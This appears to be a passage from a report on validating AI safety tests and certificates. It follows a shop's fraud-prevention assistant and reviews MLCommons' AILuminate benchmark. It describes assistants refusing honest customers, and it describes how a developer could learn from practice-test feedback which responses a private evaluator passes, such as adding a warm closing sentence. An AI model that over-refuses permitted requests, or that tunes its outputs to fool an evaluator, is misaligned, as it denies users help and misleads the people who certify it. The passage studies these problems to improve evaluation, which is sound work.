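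The number of honest customers refused can be large because they vastly outnumber fraudsters. The shop has about 400,000 conversations a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Cutting the unsafe rate from 4% to 1% prevents about 60 frauds, worth at most £3,000. Suppose one honest conversation in twenty looks a little like fraud, and the assistant goes from refusing 2% of those to refusing 12%. It would then refuse about 2,000 more honest customers each year, or 33 for each fraud prevented. The shop might still accept this to prevent disclosures of home addresses, but is unlikely to accept it to prevent frauds involving £20 cables.

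The remedy is to test both harmful and harmless requests and set a pass mark for each. The harmless items should closely resemble the harmful ones. The fraud test includes a customer whose parcel came this morning and who wants help claiming that it didn't, so the matching harmless item could be a customer whose parcel really didn't come and who wants help reporting it. A question about opening hours wouldn't distinguish between assistants, because they all answer it. The scorer also has to count evasive answers as refusals, such as three polite paragraphs that never explain how to report the missing parcel.

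Averaging the two results would let an extremely cautious assistant offset its refusals of honest customers with a low rate of unsafe responses. Suppose instead that each result has its own limit, 1% for unsafe responses and 3% for refusals of harmless look-alikes. An assistant with rates of 0.5% and 15% would fail, while one with rates of 0.8% and 2% would pass, although the first has the lower rate of unsafe responses on the fraud items.

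### What people conclude from a certificate

A certificate can lead to more harm even if the assistant has improved. Suppose that before certification, the assistant helped with 2% of the 2,000 fraud attempts each year, or 40, and that staff who checked refunds by hand stopped 24 of those, so 16 succeeded. To get the certificate, the developers reduce the unsafe rate to 1%, or 20 attempts a year. If the managers then stop the checks because of the certificate, all 20 succeed.

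A certificate can also mislead buyers because of which companies apply for it. In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe seal, which certified their privacy practices, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A seal is most valuable to a company that customers have some reason to doubt, so a scheme with lenient checks may attract untrustworthy applicants. Even with a demanding pass mark, many certificates can be wrong if most applicants are unsafe, because some of them will pass by chance.

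The certificate should therefore print its limits where a buyer will see them: the version of the assistant, the languages, the kinds of fraud and the expiry date. The certifier can test the wording on twenty shop managers first. If twelve of them think the certificate covers advice about swollen batteries, the wording needs to change. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend keeping evidence about capability, behaviour and governance separate instead of combining it into one safety score. Buyers would be less likely to misread a certificate that did this.

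### Unequal effects

An overall rate can hide a bad result for a minority. If 10% of the fraud items are in Polish, and the assistant's unsafe rate is 5% in Polish and 0.5% in English, the overall rate is 0.95%, which is below the 1% mark. The shop passes, although its assistant is ten times as likely to help a thief who writes in Polish get into a Polish-speaking customer's account. Developers will also have little reason to work on Polish, because a small improvement in English lowers the overall rate as much as a large one in Polish.

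The National Fair Housing Alliance encountered a related problem when it examined whether language models steer homebuyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, it writes that the most important decisions came at the start, when it defined what to measure. If the definition leaves out discrimination, even a well-run evaluation will not detect it. The alliance asks NIST to recommend reporting results separately for each legally protected group and testing whether a model treats identical requests differently depending on who makes them. It adds that developers often optimise their models for evaluation frameworks, so an omission in official guidance can affect many products. The signatories are campaigners and the letter gives no figures from the housing study, but its argument about omissions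 does not depend on those figures.

The shop can run such a comparison cheaply by writing 500 honest refund requests and sending each one twice, once with an English name and once with a Polish name. Suppose the assistant refuses 15 requests only under the Polish name and 4 only under the English one. Differences between the requests cannot explain this, because the two versions of each request are identical except for the name. If the name had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

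Small providers face a different disadvantage, because the evidence costs about the same for a business of any size. A chain with millions of customers can spread the cost of 299 items, several human raters and a fraud investigator, but a shop with one owner cannot. Even with the money, a shop that sees 40 fraud attempts a year would need seven and a half years to observe 299. If the certifier ignores this, small shops may give up their AI assistants or buy from the few suppliers that already have certificates. The certifier could instead let them pool their conversations or share one validation study, as American employment law has encouraged small employers to do.

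### A precedent in American employment law

In the United States, whether an employer must validate a test has long depended on the test's effects. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted by four federal agencies, sets out one set of principles for every test that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people. An employer need not validate a test that has no adverse impact, meaning one that does not put members of any race, sex or ethnic group at a substantial disadvantage. If a test does have adverse impact, the agencies treat it as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, removes the impact or finds another justification in law.

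The usual trigger is the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest one. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7, which is below 0.8 and generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies may discount a low ratio when the numbers are too small to mean much, such as the 0.6 that results from hiring 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. They may also count a ratio above 0.8 as evidence if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

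The Guidelines accept three kinds of study. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance, normally at the 5% significance level. A content study shows that the test represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. An employer cannot rely mainly on a content study for a test of traits or mental processes. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not claim that an assistant is "honest" merely because experts found the test items relevant.

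The agencies never accept a test's name, its reputation, the seller's promotional literature or the number of companies that use it as evidence that the test is valid. A certifier could adopt this list unchanged for AI benchmarks, which people often trust because of their names and long use.

An employer may use a criterion-related study from elsewhere if the study clearly shows that the test is valid, the people in both jobs do substantially the same work, and the study examines fairness for each group that matters in the employer's labour market. If the study did not examine fairness and the employer cannot feasibly do so, the employer may still use the study for the time being. Even then, the employer may not rely on it if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly. By the same reasoning, a furniture shop could use the electronics shop's evidence if its assistant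 faced the same kinds of fraud and had similar tools, and if the evidence covered the languages its customers use. A refund limit of £500 instead of £50 would probably rule this out, because it would attract more determined fraudsters.

The legal future of these rules is in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that they are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal effects, regardless of likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race. It also said the validation rules demand far more than the Civil Rights Act, which it reads as requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It counted 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and warned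 that such burdens discourage new ways of hiring.

Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, takes the opposite view and defends liability for unequal effects as one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, argues that under the Act an AI screener, like any older test, must measure what the job requires.

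The opinion repealed nothing and describes the Guidelines as still in effect. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, explained that private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal effects. Two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). But the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the rules. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives November 2026 as the projected date, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rescission had appeared by early December. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its own regulations, but it kept the requirements that hiring practices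 be job-related and rest on a sound job analysis.

This law applies directly to an AI system that sorts job applications, because the system is itself a selection procedure, but it is only an analogy for a safety test such as the shop's. The analogy fails in several places. A criterion-related study needs many employees who took the same test and then did the same job, and the shop has only one assistant. Borrowed evidence also goes out of date far sooner for AI, because a supplier can replace a language model overnight, while a job may stay much the same for ten years.

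The Guidelines' rule for when validation is required also suits AI tests poorly. The duty begins when a test excludes too many members of some group, so a hiring test that everyone passes has no adverse impact and needs no study. But if every assistant passes a safety test, the test may have passed every dangerous one, and the harm falls on customers, who were not the ones tested. For AI, the duty to validate should therefore begin when an authority decides to rely on the result, regardless of pass rates.

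## Compile the evidence and review it: AILuminate as a worked case

By now the electronics shop has a written claim, a set of items, a labelled sample, several retests and a pass mark, probably spread over a dozen folders. A certifier cannot judge a test from scattered files, and in two years nobody at the shop may remember why disclosures have a separate limit. The shop therefore compiles a validity file, the set of documents in which a test's developer sets out the claim, the evidence for it and its limits.

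### What goes into the file

The Standards' chapter on documentation requires developers to explain what a test is for, which uses they recommend and what supports those uses, and to warn against foreseeable misuses. Developers must also revise the documents whenever they change the test substantially. For a behavioural test, the required documentation comes to ten parts. The entries in the last column are invented.

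| Part | What the developer records | An entry in the shop's file |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and excluded uses | System, users, behaviour and decision | "Version 3.2, text only. Says nothing about forged photographs." |
| Content plan | Domain, categories, weights, reviewers' ratings, omissions | "Reviewers rejected 31 items, 19 because the customer's purpose was unclear." |
| Administration | Settings, software, number of runs, exclusions | "We resend a request once if it times out." |
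| Scorer study | Rubric, scorer version, human labels, error rates | "The judge wrongly flagged 6 of 300 safe conversations." |
| Reliability | Variation across items, wordings, runs and laboratories | "We got 0.6%, and a second laboratory got 0.9%." |
| Structure | Separate rates, and reasons for combining them | "We report disclosures separately because one costs far more than a false refund." |
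| Other measures and use | Comparisons with other tests and with real conversations | "Investigators found 14 unsafe responses to 400 real fraud attempts." |
| Pass mark | Reasons, error rates, permitted attempts | "1%, from a tolerable loss of £1,000 a year." |
| Consequences | Expected effects, indicators, results of reviews | "Refusals of honest requests rose from 2% to 3%." |
| Version history | Every change, and what the developer rechecked | "4 May: the supplier updated the judge. 2 of 400 marks changed." |

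Every entry should link to the raw data behind it so that a reviewer can recalculate the figure. The file should also keep unfavourable results. If the raters' kappa was 0.48 under the first rubric and 0.81 after the shop rewrote it, a reviewer who sees only the 0.81 won't know how much the agreement depends on the rubric's wording.

### Who should review it

A review needs someone who understands measurement, someone who knows the hazard, and someone who can run the code. One person seldom has all three skills. The reviewers should repeat some of the work, not just read about it. For example, they could recalculate the unsafe rate from the raw marks and mark 50 conversations that they choose themselves.

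Reviewers' independence depends mainly on who picks them and what happens if they find a fault. An organisation that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. It is safer for the certifier to appoint the reviewer, set the fee before the work starts and guarantee the reviewer's right to publish. Nobody should review a test if they wrote its items, supply the language model under test or sell the judge. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic chose not to block it, and a certification scheme should not have to rely on such goodwill.

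Accreditation adds another check, this time on the auditors. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first body it had authorised to issue those certificates. But these auditors examine how a company assigns responsibility and handles risk, so their accreditation does not show that they can judge a scorer study.

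### Open evidence and secret items

A reviewer needs to see individual items and responses, but any item that becomes public may end up in a model's training data. In April 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argued that evaluators should publish each item's text, the test conditions, the model's response and the score in a standard format whenever law and ethics allow. Every test run already produces this data, but most evaluators discard it after calculating the total score.

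To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One benchmark in it, bAbI Task 15, is meant to test simple deduction with questions such as which animal a wolf called Emily is afraid of. An analysis of the responses sorted the items into three groups, which largely followed the animal in the correct answer. Some models' scores may therefore partly reflect a habit of naming certain animals, which an overall score could not have revealed. In a safety test, the same kind of analysis might show that nearly all the failures come from prompts that begin "I am a security researcher".

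The paper argues that publishing test items need not worsen contamination, because developers can filter out only the items they know about, and outsiders with item-level results can investigate suspicious scores. This is persuasive for research benchmarks but less so for a compliance test, because a developer whose certificate depends on the items has a reason not to filter them out. OpenEval also draws on widely used benchmarks such as MMLU, so it does not show what would happen if a certifier published a secret test. The paper does accept held-out items, verified access and delayed release for such cases.

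| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Everything | Developers can train on the items, deliberately or by accident |
| Private held-out set | Only the totals | Faulty items stay hidden, and everybody has to trust the owner |
| Confidential access | Whatever the agreement allows | The public has to trust a few reviewers, who could leak the items |

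Reviewers can sometimes analyse confidential data without receiving it. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, participants submitted code that predicted whether an AI system had answered an item correctly, and the organisers ran it on responses they had never released. A reviewer could similarly send a certifier code to estimate how closely related the items are or to find items with odd results. But reviewers of the content need to read the items themselves, for example to judge whether a request for a false damage report is realistic.

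A compliance test can combine all three arrangements. The certifier publishes a random sample of the items, keeps the rest secret, lets appointed reviewers read everything, and releases items when it retires them. The sample has to be random because otherwise the certifier could publish only the best items.

### How AILuminate works

AILuminate is a good case to review because MLCommons designed it for industry use and has documented it unusually well. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots on twelve hazards. Five can lead to physical harm: child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, and sex-related crimes. Another five cause other kinds of harm: hate, defamation, nonviolent crimes, and violations of privacy or of intellectual property. The last two, sexual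 content and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law, are harmful only in some contexts.

Three suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, one for practice and one kept hidden for the official test. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Half of the prompts are written as if by a naive user who asks directly, and the rest as if by someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert who keeps adapting an attack. The public can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest.

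In version 1.0, several language models jointly marked each response as violating or not violating the written standard. MLCommons keeps the choice of models and the way it combines their marks secret, so that developers cannot build the same evaluator into a product as a filter. The share of violating responses then determines an overall grade and a grade for each hazard:

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
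|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's share |

MLCommons bases the reference on the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two scores, which guarantees that at least two such systems are graded Good or better.

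The benchmark has changed several times. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* presented a forerunner with 43,090 items built from templates, and warned that it "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". Version 1.1 added French on 11 February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Version 1.2 introduced the single evaluator that Messing mentions, but an MLCommons page online in June 2026 still described an ensemble and listed Chinese and Hindi as in development. Version 1.2 is the latest named in these sources, and in September 2026 the menu on MLCommons' website listed separate safety, jailbreak, agentic and multimodal benchmarks without version numbers. A certifier should therefore ask MLCommons which version and which evaluator produced a grade.

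AILuminate grades are not certificates, although MLCommons wants to bring the two closer. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program plans to offer a risk label for buyers and a testing service for developers, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify which measurements would show whether a model's risk is acceptable. MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a future standard on what makes a good benchmark.

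### The published evidence

The table below shows what evidence the version 1.0 paper and a Q&A page on version 1.1 contain for each part of a validity file. "Not found" means that neither document contains the evidence, though MLCommons may hold it privately.

| Evidence | Status | What there is |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and excluded uses | Published | Scope, types of user and a long list of limits |
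| Test content | Partial | Hazard definitions and checks of the prompts, but no comparison with dangerous requests from real users |
| Administration | Published | Open-source software and rules on settings |
| How models arrive at responses | Not found | No check on whether models recognise the test |
| Scorer | Partial | The general design, but no numerical error rates in the text |
| Reliability | Partial | Estimated error bands for the evaluator, but no combined estimate for all sources of error |
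| Structure | Not found | No analysis of whether twelve hazards belong in one grade |
| Other measures | Partial | One older model with less safety training, included as a control |
| Behaviour in use | Not found | No comparison with outcomes |
| Pass mark | Partial | A clear grading rule, but no argument from tolerable harm |
| Consequences | Not found | Rules against gaming, but no study of effects |
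| Version history | Partial | Numbered releases, but no published comparison of the old and new evaluators |

The content evidence is reasonable for the definitions but weak for the prompts. Fifteen volunteers each checked the realism of 30 to 50 prompts. They therefore read at most 750 across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000. The definitions also leave out some important harms. A response with medical advice is acceptable in its category if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct, so a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose could pass if it also tells the user to consult a doctor.

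Ghosh and colleagues also published a questionnaire covering about 50 ways a benchmark can fail and the precautions MLCommons did and did not take. For example, MLCommons did not search the web for its prompts and does not monitor the internet for leaked ones. Few developers are this open about what they left undone. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how such a list of failure modes grew out of problems with version 0.5 and became BenchRisk, a method for scoring benchmarks.

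The questionnaire is still a self-assessment, and "Peter and Kurt", apparently two of the paper's authors, vouched for the entries. One entry, that the evaluator reliably achieves a low rate of false alarms, is hard to reconcile with the main text, which says the rate is high because MLCommons tuned the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible. An outside reviewer would have asked for the false-alarm figures.

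False alarms matter a great deal for these grades. A perfectly safe system would miss Excellent if the evaluator wrongly flagged more than 12 of its 12,000 responses. For the other grades, Ghosh and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel, because the evaluator makes similar mistakes about the reference system. Only part of it does. Suppose the evaluator catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, and the reference system's true rate is 1%:

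| True rate | Grade it deserves | Measured rate | Measured rate divided by the reference's 1.9% | Grade it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Poor | 4.6% | 2.4 | Fair |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 1.4% | 0.7 | Good |

The false alarms add nearly the same amount to every system's rate. This moves all the ratios towards 1, so bad systems look better than they are and good ones look worse.

Hidden prompts protect the test against memorisation, but a developer can still learn which kinds of response the evaluator passes. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which covers version 1.1, developers can run an online practice test that uses the same private evaluator as the official test and shows how it classified individual prompts. A developer could collect thousands of these classifications and discover, for example, that a warm closing sentence makes a borderline response pass.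 Exploiting this would raise its scores on both tests, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Human raters or a different evaluator could detect it.

The official test returns only a grade report, without individual results. This protects the prompts, but the developer of a system graded Fair cannot find out whether the evaluator was wrong. MLCommons keeps the responses to check its evaluator, so it could give a reviewer confidential access to them.

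Such a reviewer would also be more independent than the people who have studied the benchmark so far. Google and Meta employees helped develop AILuminate, and both companies' systems were among the first that MLCommons graded. MLCommons responds that its directors have a duty to the organisation, that the process was open and that several outside companies wrote the prompts. These protections are sensible, but none is an outside check of the results. Even Messing, whose experiment found large differences between judges on AILuminate responses, is affiliated with MLCommons. The experiment also used judges other than the official evaluator, so its figures do not describe that evaluator.

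### What a grade permits a certifier to conclude

Suppose a chatbot receives an overall grade of Good for English. The test used single English messages with little or moderate deception, in twelve hazard categories. The evidence supports roughly the conclusion that, for these messages, the evaluator marked about as many responses as violating for the chatbot in its tested configuration as for the reference system. This is useful to a company choosing between two general-purpose chatbots.

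If the reference system's unsafe rate is 4%, a grade of Good covers any rate from 2% to 6%, so it does not establish that the chatbot's rate is below 1%. The page on version 1.1 describes Good both as "competitive" and as the minimum acceptable level of safety. These claims differ, because every competitive product could still be unacceptable. A certifier also needs the separate grades for the twelve hazard categories, since a chatbot that gives violating responses to 12% of the prompts about suicide and to none of the others has an overall rate of 1%.

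A good grade also does not show that a chatbot can withstand a determined attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received grades of Good or Very Good under standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. The grade does not measure usefulness either. MLCommons accepts that a chatbot could do well by refusing everything, but believes such systems are rare.

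MLCommons hopes that benchmarks like AILuminate will do for AI what crash-test ratings did for cars. Researchers can compare a car's rating with injuries in real crashes. They need to make a similar comparison for AILuminate before anyone can say that a better grade means less harm.

The electronics shop cannot substitute its language model's AILuminate grade for a test of its own assistant. Fraud is one of several financial crimes in the nonviolent category, which also covers personal, property, drug, weapons and computer crimes. If the suppliers divided the 1,000 prompts evenly among these six types, only about 170 concern financial crime. None of the prompts are in Polish, and none give the assistant a refund tool or reveal the customer's purpose over several messages. MLCommons' rules also require anyone who adds a new system prompt to a tested system to present the resulting system as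 untested.

### When to repeat the validation

A validity file describes the test as it was on a particular date. Some later changes need only a short check, while others undermine most of the evidence:

| Change | First check | When to repeat the full study |
|---|---|---|
| New scorer version | Rescore the stored human-labelled responses | The error rates have changed enough to alter a verdict |
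| New items | Have reviewers sort them, and run old and new items on the same systems | The content plan has changed, or the new items give clearly different rates |
| New kind of system | Compare its inputs, tools and possible actions with the claim | It can do things that the items do not test |
| New language | Have native speakers review the items and label responses | Always, before certifying anything in that language |
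| Saturation | Count how many responses separate a pass from a fail | One or two responses decide the result |
| Evidence of leakage | Compare exposed items with fresh ones | The exposed items have lost their value, and no equivalent reserve set exists |

AILuminate has already met two of these triggers. Version 1.2 changed the evaluator, so evidence about the previous ensemble does not describe the new one. French needed its own evidence because a translated prompt can be easier to refuse, and an evaluator may misjudge French responses. An agentic benchmark is a larger change, since an agent that moves money can fail in quite different ways from a chatbot that only writes text.

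Saturation can make a grade meaningless even though the formula still works. Suppose the reference system improves until it gives only 2 violating responses to the 1,000 prompts for one hazard. Another system would get Excellent for one violating response, Good for two and Fair for three. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the rate was 42.9%, compared with 54.5% among those more than five years old. A certifier should therefore watch the scores and not wait for a scheduled review.

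Comparing results on public and hidden prompts is more precise with sets as large as AILuminate's. If a system's violation rate is 0.5% on the public practice prompts and 1.0% on the hidden ones, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, assuming the prompts are unrelated to one another. Detecting a leak of the hidden prompts requires fresh ones, which MLCommons holds in reserve for this purpose.

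A small retest can detect a large rise in an assistant's unsafe rate. Suppose the rate was 1% in the last full test, and the certifier runs 300 new, unrelated items after a minor update. It decides beforehand that eight or more unsafe responses will trigger the full study. If the rate hasn't changed, the retest will trigger the full study about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will do so about 98% of the time, but if the rate has doubled to 2%, only about a quarter of the time. If there are fewer than eight unsafe responses, the certifier can conclude that the update probably did no great damage, but not that the assistant still meets a 1% limit.

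A retest with the same kind of items, however many, also cannot show that the content plan is out of date. If the shop lets its assistant issue gift cards, the unsafe rate on the old fraud items may not change, because none of them involves a gift card. The shop then has to revisit the claim and the content plan, write and review new items, check the judge on the new responses, and reconsider the pass mark, since a stolen gift card may cost more than £50.

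Certificates also need to identify the evidence behind them. MLCommons requires anyone who advertises an official grade to state the language, benchmark, version, system and date of retrieval. Results from withdrawn versions must carry a prominent warning that they are obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. The shop's certifier could adopt both rules and also require the scorer's version.
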